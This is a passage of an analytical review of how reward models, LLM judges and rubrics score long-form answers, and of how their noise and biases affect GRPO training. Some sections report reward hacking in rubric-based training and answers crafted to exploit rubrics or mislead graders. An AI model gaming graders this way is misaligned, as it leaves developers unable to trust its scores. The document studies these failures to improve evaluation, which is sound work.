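The results don't show that the benchmark simply favours the models behind its labels, or their relatives. GPT-4o produced the first round of labels but has the lowest overall score in the main table. When it chose directly among the four answers, it agreed with the final labels on only 46.5% of the question-answering items and 56.9% of the writing items. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relative of the model that checked the labels, did no better than average on the tasks where that check applied. GPT-4o's result is still worrying, because if it can't reproduce labels it helped to make, those labels depend heavily on the procedure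 used to make them.

The selection of items also makes the test easier than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's check removed close calls. The chosen answers came largely from commercial models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models, so a reward model could do well by recognising the style of a stronger writer. The chosen answers are also longer on average in every task, by a third or more outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that detail is a virtue in a long answer, but a scorer that only counted words might do quite well. GRPO training offers fewer such clues, because one policy writes all the answers in a group.

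Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGenAlign*, compared their model-written labels with human judgements. They built 33,000 pairs of answers for training and 1,500 for testing, drawn from three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising news articles. Two of 12 language models wrote the answers in each pair. OpenAI's o3 compared the answers three times, and the majority verdict became the label.

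To check o3's labels, three people with journalism degrees or majors judged 100 pairs from each task. Their majority verdict agreed with o3 on 81% of the 300 pairs, ranging from 77% in question answering to 83% for restaurant descriptions. The margin of error for the overall figure is about 4 percentage points.

Eight existing reward models agreed with o3's labels on 73% to 78% of the test pairs. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own data reached 85.9%, so it agreed with o3 more often than the people did. How often would it agree with people? Let $a$ be the classifier's agreement with the labels and $h$ the labels' agreement with people. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, the classifier agrees with people at a rate of

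$$ah+(1-a)(1-h)=0.859\times0.81+0.141\times0.19\approx0.72$$

The second term counts the cases where the classifier disagrees with an o3 label that people also reject. The classifier's agreement with people would be 95% if all its disagreements with o3 were of this kind, and 67% if none were. Its 85.9% agreement with o3 is compatible with any figure in that range.

Zhang and colleagues call the setting "long-context", and most of the length is in the inputs. The news summaries and the answers to web questions are only a few sentences long, so the results are better evidence about model-written labels than about long answers.

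### When people write the labels

*LFQA-E* has human labels for 7,323 comparisons (its conclusion gives a slightly higher number). The questions come from Reddit and Chinese exams, and the answers are about a paragraph long. Two experts checked each reference answer and discarded it if either found it invalid. To keep the comparisons difficult, the researchers paired human answers that had similar votes or marks, and paired answers by Llama 3 8B with answers by GPT-3.5 because the two models had similar rankings at the time.

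Many scorers did poorly even though they could consult the reference answer. People with doctorates agreed with the labels on 79.9% of comparisons. GPT-5 reached 62.5% and GPT-4o 57.5%. Two Skywork classifiers scored 54.0% and 52.2%, about the same as ROUGE (52.6%) and BERTScore (53.3%).

As in *Long-form RewardBench*, ties explain part of the result. When the annotators declared a tie, the best of seven language models agreed on only 9.2% of the English comparisons and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. Without the tied comparisons, GPT-4o's score rose to 63.9%, the better Skywork classifier's to 57.6%, and ROUGE's to 55.7%, still close behind the classifier.

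The scorers also disagreed with one another. On the English comparisons, Cohen's kappa was 0.43 between GPT-4o and o1-mini, but only 0.06 between o1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, although all three had similar accuracy. Training a policy against two equally accurate judges could therefore produce different behavior depending on which judge is used.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, tests reward models on creative writing. Its benchmark has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. An automated filter first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Three trained annotators then rated each remaining text from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very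 different. The annotators therefore saw a clear difference in quality within each pair that serious errors or length could not explain.

Four classifiers averaged 52.7%, and 14 general language models averaged 53.9%. The paper calls the classifiers' result indistinguishable from chance, but one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the English pairs, which is well above chance with 1,200 pairs. Two other classifiers have identical English results in all eight genres, almost certainly because of a copying error, so the classifiers' average is uncertain.

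The paper's abstract contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative reward models. That is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Some of the large differences between genres are also fragile. On Chinese poetry, one classifier scored 18.2% and another scored 81.8%, which match 2 and 9 correct out of 11.

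Two later papers also found that generative models did better than classifiers on creative writing, but by different margins. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports 68.3% accuracy for its own generative model on stories labelled by experts, and 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry classifier. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for its own model, about 78% for the best classifiers and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A classifier's accuracy on writing evidently depends heavily on the test.

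Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B appears in enough of these studies to show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Source of labels | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mixed | 50% | 93.1% |
| OpenGenAlign | o3 | 50% | 72.9% |
| Long-form RewardBench | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro; a rule for mathematics | 32% | 68.2% |
| LFQA-E, without ties | People | 50% | 57.6% |
| Beyond Correctness, English | People | 50% | 53.1% |

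The tests with human labels also have harder pairs, so these results don't establish that the classifier agrees with other models and not with people. No test gives both human and model labels for the same set of long answers. Relabelling a few hundred items from *Long-form RewardBench* by hand would help a lot in determining whether the difference comes from who labelled the pairs or how hard they are.

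### Newer judges and longer texts

The models in most of these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues tested more recent judges in June 2026, using expert labels and texts that average 9,250 tokens. Their benchmark, *LongJudgeBench*, combines six datasets, including part of the creative-writing collection from *Beyond Correctness*. For another dataset, they paid experts about $2,260 to annotate 640 research reports, which kept their original tables and layout.

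The table shows how often five of the judges, given no reference answer or rubric, agreed with the experts. The task in the last column is to judge whether a long piece of reasoning reaches a correct answer.

| Judge | Research reports | Creative writing | Systematic reviews | Content of scientific surveys | Correctness of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 51% | 59% | 51% | 75% | 62% |
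| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 58% | 46% | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43% | 59% | 54% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 53% | 41% | 33% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 51% | 56% | 28% | 40% |
| *Average length in tokens* | *10,131* | *3,509* | *4,764* | *28,758* | *3,053* |

Ties again lower some of these figures, because when a judge gives two reports the same score, the comparison counts as wrong unless the experts also declared a tie. GPT-5.2's 36% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it tends to score worse reports higher. The judges ran at temperature 0, so the figures leave out most run-to-run variation.

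Length again explains little. The surveys are by far the longest texts, and three of the five judges did best on them. On the systematic reviews, which are about a sixth as long, the judges had to compare how much insight the texts offered, and none scored above 56%.

Low agreement on research reports may partly reflect disagreement among experts. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on only 55.0% of pairs, so GLM-5.1's 51% may not be far below what a human expert would achieve. The comparison is rough because the reports and the labelling differed.

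A smaller study, *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), seems much more favourable. Five annotators reviewed a judge's scores for 10 research reports on 254 criteria and called 97.5% of the judgements reasonable, but they saw the judge's score and reasoning before giving their own opinion. Hwang and colleagues found that experts often gave up their original verdict after seeing that a judge had disagreed, so such approval is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

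A reference answer helped most where it could serve as an answer key. When Chen and colleagues supplied references for the reasoning task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 60% to 89% and GPT-4o mini from 40% to 80%. On research reports, a reference raised GPT-5.2 from 36% to 51% but lowered GPT-4o mini from 35% to 24%. On systematic reviews, it lowered agreement in four of seven judge configurations. *RAVEL* (2026) found a larger benefit on writing tasks. It removed parts of a judge's instructions one at a time and compared the judge's preferences with human ratings. A high-quality reference mattered more than rubrics and improved agreement by 36% on complete pieces of writing.

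## Do rubrics make the score of a long answer dependable?

A rubric makes a score easier to inspect, and a carefully built one can make the score more accurate. But a rubric can miss an answer's flaw, and a judge can misapply even a complete rubric. A hastily written rubric can make a judge less accurate than using no rubric.

### Adding up the criteria

A judge who rates a report on a blood pressure drug from 0 to 10 has to decide what such a report should contain and how much each part matters, as well as whether this report delivers it. With a rubric, someone makes the first two decisions in advance by listing criteria and giving each a weight. The judge then only decides whether the report meets each criterion. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

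$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here is an invented rubric for the drug report. It uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025): 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says how far the drug lowers blood pressure | 1.0 | Yes |
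| Names the main side effects | 1.0 | Yes |
| Says who should not take it | 0.7 | Yes |
| Compares it with an older drug | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids claims that the trials don't support | 0.9 | Yes |

The report meets criteria with a combined weight of 3.6 out of 3.9, so it scores 0.92. If the judge overlooks the paragraph on side effects, the score drops to 2.6/3.9, or 0.67. If the judge instead makes a mistake about the older drug, the score rises by only 0.08, to 1.

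With more criteria, each verdict counts for less. If $k$ criteria have equal weights and the judge gets each one wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{k}}$$

For an error rate of 8%, that is 0.12 with five criteria and 0.06 with twenty. As with repeated runs of one judge, averaging helps only against errors that don't all shift the score in the same direction.

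How a rubric treats pitfalls also affects the score. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them positively, as in the last row of the table, so a blank page would score 0.9/3.9, or 0.23, for making no unsupported claims. (In GRPO, a bonus that every answer in the group receives cancels out.) Other rubrics give the mistake itself a negative weight, so a blank page scores 0 and an unsupported claim lowers the score by 0.30 instead of 0.23. The two conventions are easy to mix up. In one of Gunjal's sample rubrics, a criterion requires the answer to avoid a certain mistake about solubility but has a weight of −1. Used as printed, it would penalise an answer for avoiding the mistake. The training runs with weighted sums avoided this problem because they used the category weights instead.

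### From fixed principles to a rubric for every question

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI (2022), which guided training with one fixed set of written principles for all questions. Gunjal and colleagues used a separate rubric for each question. They had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, based on reference answers and averaging 7.5 criteria per rubric. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

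In one version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge checked each criterion separately and the formula above combined the verdicts. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall, so the best results still came from a single judgement of the whole answer, with the rubric as a guide.

The next table shows how policies trained with different rewards scored on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

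| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No reference answer or rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Training with a reference answer raised the HealthBench score about as much as training with a rubric written without one, and combining the two raised it more than either did alone. HealthBench somewhat favours the policies trained on rubrics because it also uses rubrics to score answers.

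Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics make the result depend less on which judge a developer uses. Policies trained by judges of different sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them. Every judge produced a better policy with a rubric, but the range of scores narrowed only slightly. The rubric weights made little difference in a separate comparison, where removing them raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

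Some later rubrics are much longer. Those analysed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) average 26 criteria per question. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion in one call, and the score is a normalised weighted sum of those verdicts. Some systems also revise the rubric while the policy trains.

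### When the rubric is at fault

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a rubric can miss errors. In one example, an answer says that Paris is the capital of France but places it in Asia, and a rubric that checks only the capital gives it full marks. In the other, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without specifying the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. One extra criterion would catch the Paris error, but a 3,000-token report can contain any number of false statements that nobody thought to list.

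Rubrics can also contain criteria that favor the worse answer or reward the same quality several times. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the accuracy of two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the judges on paired answers from JudgeBench, whose questions have correct answers, and PPE, which contains human preferences between chatbot replies. The table gives each judge's accuracy.

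| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined by Shen and colleagues | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Both judges scored below 50% on JudgeBench, worse than guessing, when they used a rubric written from the question alone. Ties may partly explain this, because an answer wins only if its total is strictly higher, and vague criteria often apply equally to both answers.

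The refinement starts from eight sample answers to the question, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model proposes criteria, then splits any criterion that more than two of the samples meet, because such a criterion does little to separate good answers from better ones. The method discards near-duplicates and criteria that favour answers by a much weaker model, and it stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

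Shen and colleagues explain the removal of duplicates with a bound on the probability that the weighted total picks the wrong answer:

$$P(\text{wrong})\le \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion points towards the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes the size of the criteria's errors and how far they occur together. Suppose that $m$ criteria are equally informative, with the same weight, an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of any two. The fraction becomes

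$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Twenty criteria provide twenty times as much information as one when $\rho=0$, but only 1.9 times as much when $\rho=0.5$, and adding more criteria at that correlation can't raise the figure above 2. The final step of the method therefore chooses weights that correct for these correlations. On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

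GPT-4o's 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench probably overstates how much a refined rubric would help in scoring an essay. A model that has read Gemini's correct solution can write it into the rubric, which then works as an answer key. When the sample answers came only from GPT-4o, accuracy reached just 62.3%. On PPE, which is closer to essay scoring, GPT-4o gained 6.6 points and Llama gained 4.0.

Yang and colleagues look for omissions in a rubric by trying to exploit them. In each of up to seven rounds, one model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion despite a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks and a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. They keep the revision only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

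Averaged over nine sets of comparisons, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics written directly from the question and 73.97% for the best earlier method. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the gain came mostly from better criteria. Accuracy dropped to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer, perhaps because some of those defects were imaginary. The full method still relies on a language model to confirm defects, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this model's errors can end up in the rubric.

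Which model wrote the rubrics made a larger difference than whether they were repaired. GLM-5.1's first drafts reached 85.4% on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's repaired rubrics reached 73.6%. GPT-4.1 mini applied both sets, so the difference comes from the rubrics. Here too, the stronger model may simply have known more of the correct answers.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether generated rubrics reward an honest answer over one written to exploit the rubric, using tasks that have no honest solution as posed. On 45 tasks selected for a stress test, every model's rubrics failed at least 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed an official list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed. The exact rates are sensitive to how the final check is set up. For one model's rubrics, with the same answers and the same judge scores, three set-ups gave failure rates of 33.3%,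 75.6% and 66.7%.

Rubrics also tend to omit checks for false claims and unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid unwanted content. This is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but can't list every way an answer could mislead.

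They then compared a model's medical answers before and after training on such rubrics. Given the rubric, three strong judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, judges of the same class preferred the original model on 78.4%. On 7-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges without a rubric are also language models, so these results don't show which verdict was right. However, the losses were in qualities that the rubrics barely covered.

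### When the judge misapplies a good rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the judge's errors separately by giving different judges the same answers and rubrics. They took the majority vote of their three strong judges as the correct verdict. The table shows errors as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: undeserved credit | Medicine: credit wrongly refused | Science: undeserved credit | Science: credit wrongly refused |
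|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three are more often too generous than too strict. If every criterion had the same weight, GPT-4o mini would score the science answers 19.8 − 4.4 = 15.4 percentage points too high on average. A longer rubric would reduce the random part of its error but not this inflation. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge for training.

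Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit but all three strong judges did not. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria would partly fix the first kind of mistake.

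*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of criteria that a model has to judge. The paper deals with questions about images, not long texts, and divides the criteria into verifiable and fuzzy ones. For a verifiable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a list, and a program compares it with the correct value. The model never sees the correct value during extraction, so it can't copy it. For a fuzzy criterion, such as whether the answer means the same as a reference, the model judges the answer and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

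Yu and colleagues trained this model on the median verdict of several frontier models for each criterion. If three of them give 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1, so one mistaken model doesn't change the label, but a mistake that most of them share becomes the label. In live scoring, the trained model works alone, and no median is taken.

After this training, the model handled 95.0% of criteria correctly, up from 71.7%, and got every criterion right in 87.3% of answers, up from 51.9%. The labels for this test also came from a vote among models, so the figures measure agreement with those models, not with people. The main experiments don't isolate the effect of the median. The rubrics also had only about three criteria each, and errors add up over a longer list, as they do in claim checking.

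The comparing program barely changed accuracy on normal answers (95.0% with it and 95.3% without). It helped on answers that Yu and colleagues had constructed to cause grading errors, reducing undeserved credit from 15.1% to 11.5% for answers with no final conclusion and from 21.2% to 18.0% for deliberate attacks. Even with the program, attacks received undeserved credit on 21.4% of the verifiable criteria, compared with 13.7% of the fuzzy ones. A language model still extracts the value that the program compares, and an attacker can mislead the model at that step. Policies trained with the whole system scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 image benchmarks than policies trained only on checkable final answers.

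The system also sets the entire reward to 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion. In the drug example, a report without side effects would then score 0 instead of 0.67, because optional extras couldn't make up for the omission. But a single wrong verdict on an essential criterion would also drop a good report from 0.92 to 0.

In a long report, a program could check a stated dose or date in this way, but not whether the report clearly explains why older patients need a lower dose.

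### Do experts agree with the verdicts?

A reader who objects to a score of 0.67 can see that the judge marked the side effects as missing, and check the report for them. It is still a matter of judgement whether side effects deserve the same weight as effectiveness, and whether the list of criteria is complete. Many individual verdicts also require judgement, such as whether one vague sentence about dizziness counts as naming the side effects.

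HealthBench compares a judge's verdicts on single criteria with physicians' verdicts. It uses macro-F1, which, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, counts "met" and "not met" equally even if one is much more common. For each of the two verdicts,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of times the judge correctly gives that verdict, $FP$ the number of times it gives it wrongly and $FN$ the number of times it misses it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values. If answers fail 80 of 100 criteria, a judge that always says "not met" agrees with the physicians 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

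When GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench answers, its agreement with physicians reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians' agreement with one another ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme, and that they disagree in about 22.5% of cases. Differences in rubric design explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, while 81.8% was specific to individual cases. Better rubric wording would therefore probably remove only a small part of the disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues report somewhat higher agreement in medicine and science, with a macro-F1 of 0.794 to 0.813 between their three strong judges and human graders.

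In these comparisons, people and models apply the same rubric, so the results can't show what the rubric omits. Gunjal and colleagues come closer to testing the total score. They paired answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions, and judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric. But telling an approved answer from an altered version is easier than choosing between two unaltered attempts. Replies in a medical chat are also usually much shorter than research reports.

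In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, annotators approved nearly all of a judge's verdicts on research reports, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own judgment. None of these studies compared rubric scores with how experts rank long reports without a rubric. Such a study would need several experts per report, because experts often disagree about which report is better.

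## What happens in training when the score is noisy or shifts?

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so the harm from a scoring error depends on how much those answers differ in quality. An error of 0.03 hardly matters when one answer is far better than the rest, but it can make training reinforce the worst answer when they are all nearly equal.

### Four nearly equal answers

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one question, and we somehow know their true quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge scores them with errors of 0.01 to 0.03:

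| Answer | True quality | Judge's score | Advantage with correct scores | Advantage with the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.87 | −1.41 | 1.17 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0 | −1.43 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.41 | −0.39 |

The judge's scores have a mean of 0.8475 and a standard deviation of about 0.019. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by such a small number turns tiny errors into large advantages. Training makes A, the worst answer, more probable and D, the best, less probable. B gets the most negative advantage, although it is exactly as good as C.

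If the true qualities are instead 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, and the judge makes the same four errors, the advantages are −1.37, −0.14, 0.06 and 1.45, almost what they would be without the errors.

Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would leave the first group in the wrong order but reduce the error's effect on training. The largest advantage in that group would be about 0.03 in size, compared with 0.28 in the varied group.

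Errors of this size are realistic, since GPT-4o mini's scores for a single item varied even more between runs in Dalerci and colleagues' tests. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.045, which is typical of those tests, the probability that the judge scores A above D is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.84-0.86}{0.045\,\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.38$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would give 0.5.

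This judge still prefers D 62% of the time, so training moves weakly in the right direction over many groups. Such noise mainly slows training. A judge's preference for longer answers is more dangerous because it shifts training in the same direction in every group.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a judge rewarding a worse result. The researchers trained a model to edit photographs to change what a person is wearing, in this case to a sheer dress with long sleeves. GPT-5-mini listed the errors in each of eight images, and a formula turned each list into a reward. One image left out the sleeves, but the judge listed no errors, so it got a perfect 1.000. Another image had the sleeves but got 0.874 because the judge listed two small flaws. A third, which the researchers considered among the best of the eight, got 0.308 for 11 listed errors.

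Training on these lists did not reduce errors. GPT-5 counted the errors in images from a fixed benchmark before and after training. The average went from 6.02 to 6.03 on one half of the benchmark and from 5.49 to 5.72 on the other. When the judge used in training instead counted errors without listing them and returned a score for each of five aspects, the averages after training were 5.31 and 5.20. This was an image task, but a judge that lists the faults of an essay could be just as inconsistent about which faults it includes and how finely it divides them.

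### Why the problem grows as the policy improves

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, argue that the reward signal weakens as training improves the policy. The policy's answers to a question become more alike, and a pointwise judge gives nearly all of them scores in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The judge's noise doesn't shrink along with the differences between the answers, so it accounts for more and more of what the policy learns. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba, call this "discriminative collapse".

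In one example query from a training run, the judge scored the same group of answers repeatedly. Each answer's score varied between repeats by an amount comparable to the differences in score between answers.

There may be even less real signal than this comparison suggests, because the spread within a group already contains noise. If the noise is independent of quality, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}}=\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

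If the noise has a standard deviation 90% as large as the observed standard deviation, it accounts for $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the variance, which leaves 19% for real differences in quality. If the two standard deviations are equal, noise accounts for all of the variance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose this single query as an illustration, so it can't show how often groups reach this state.

### Ranking the answers in a tournament

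ArenaRL ranks the answers instead of using their scores as rewards. The judge reads two answers to the same question together, along with the reasoning and searches behind them, and scores both. It repeats this with the order reversed, and the answer with the higher total wins. Comparing the answers side by side is meant to help the judge detect small differences more reliably.

Comparing every pair of answers would be expensive, so the method uses a seeded knockout tournament:

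1. The policy writes one answer with sampling switched off. This answer serves as the anchor.
2. The judge compares every other answer in the group with the anchor, which gives a provisional ranking.
3. The top-ranked answer meets the bottom-ranked one, the second meets the second from the bottom, and so on. Losers drop out.
4. An answer's final rank depends on how far it got. Average scores from earlier matches separate answers that went out in the same round.

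The provisional ranking reduces the risk that the two best answers meet in the first round. With $N$ answers, the tournament needs $N-1$ comparisons for seeding and another $N-1$ for the knockout rounds, while comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$. The next table shows how many comparisons this saves in a group of eight, and how often the trained policy's travel plans beat plans by strong commercial models.

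| Ranking method | Comparisons for 8 answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer against the anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random pairing | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons. The main experiments on travel plans and writing used groups of 16 answers, for which the knockout needs 30 comparisons instead of 120. Each comparison takes two judge calls, so the knockout still needs 60 calls per group, while scoring the answers separately takes 16.

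Zhang, Chen and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked examples and compared ArenaRL with ordinary GRPO:

| Training | Travel plans won | Research reports won | Research reports completed | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| Then GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| Then ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

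GRPO did not improve the travel plans, as one would expect if noise in the score had hidden the signal. Its apparent gain on research reports is misleading, because the win rate covers only completed reports, and GRPO's policy completed 17 out of 100. If incomplete reports counted as losses, GRPO would win about 4% of the time, slightly less than the model it started from.

These results don't isolate the effect of ranking. The judge for GRPO used the same rubric but received only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also received the reasoning and searches. Most of the unfinished reports probably came from models that ran out of room after searching too much, and a judge that receives the searches can penalise excessive searching. A fairer comparison would use a pointwise judge that also receives the reasoning and searches.

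ArenaRL's evaluation also overlaps with its training, because Qwen3-Max was the judge during training and one of the two models that decided the win rates. The published rates average its results with those of Claude 4 Sonnet. In a separate check, model verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, so the gains on travel plans and research reports are unlikely to reflect only one judge's scoring bias.

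Ranking also has a weakness of its own, which comes from how it turns ranks into rewards:

$$r_i = 1-\frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

The best answer has rank 0 and gets a reward of 1, and the worst gets a reward of 0. In a group of four, the rewards are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and after GRPO's normalisation the advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These values would be the same for the four nearly equal answers above as for four answers of very different quality. If the judge can't tell the answers apart and its ranking is effectively random, the advantages are still just as large. Side-by-side comparison may make such mistakes rarer, but the formula doesn't limit their effect on training.

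A tournament also keeps any bias that doesn't depend on the order of the reports. A judge that tends to pick longer reports will do so in both orders. Seeing a second report also won't help a judge detect an invented citation that it can't otherwise detect. One report in each group gets a reward of 1 even if all of them are bad.

Ranking also makes progress harder to follow. The average reward in every group is exactly 0.5 throughout training, so a developer needs a separate test to tell whether the policy is improving.

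### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how changing the way a judge applies a rubric affects training. They used GRPO to train two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. They tested each trained policy on two sets of questions, which gives 16 comparisons for each change. In the standard set-up, the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a critique and then gives a true-or-false verdict.

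| Change to the judge | Best result with Qwen2.5-3B | Best result with GPT-OSS-20B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
| Verdict before the critique | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 16 |

Ratings may help because they produce fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts. With verdicts, 26% to 38% of the pairs of answers in a group had the same reward, depending on the set-up. If all eight answers in a group tie, the policy learns nothing from that question. Ratings reduced ties in all eight training set-ups, but random numbers would also break ties, so fewer ties don't prove that the reward contains more information.

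The evidence for ratings is fairly weak. If the two formats were equally good, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time, and these comparisons aren't independent, since each policy supplies two of them. In 11 of the 16, the two formats' ranges (mean plus or minus one standard deviation across repeated runs) overlap. Four of the other five favour ratings. The advantage also appears almost only with GPT-OSS-20B, which belongs to the same model family as the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B.

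Asking the judge for a verdict and then a critique gave the best result in 12 of 16 comparisons, counting two ties for first place. The alternatives were asking for the critique first and asking for no critique. The result was clearly better than both alternatives in only two of those 12 comparisons. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes a bad critique and then follows it. This would explain why the smaller judge did better with the verdict first than with the critique first, but not why a verdict followed by a critique should beat a verdict alone, because in both cases the judge gives its verdict before writing any critique. Any real difference between those two must come from the wording of the instructions.

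Scoring all the criteria in one call saves money, but it can leave a small judge unable to distinguish between answers. On science questions, the share of groups in which all eight answers got the same reward rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. Those groups contributed nothing to training. The larger judge was much less affected.

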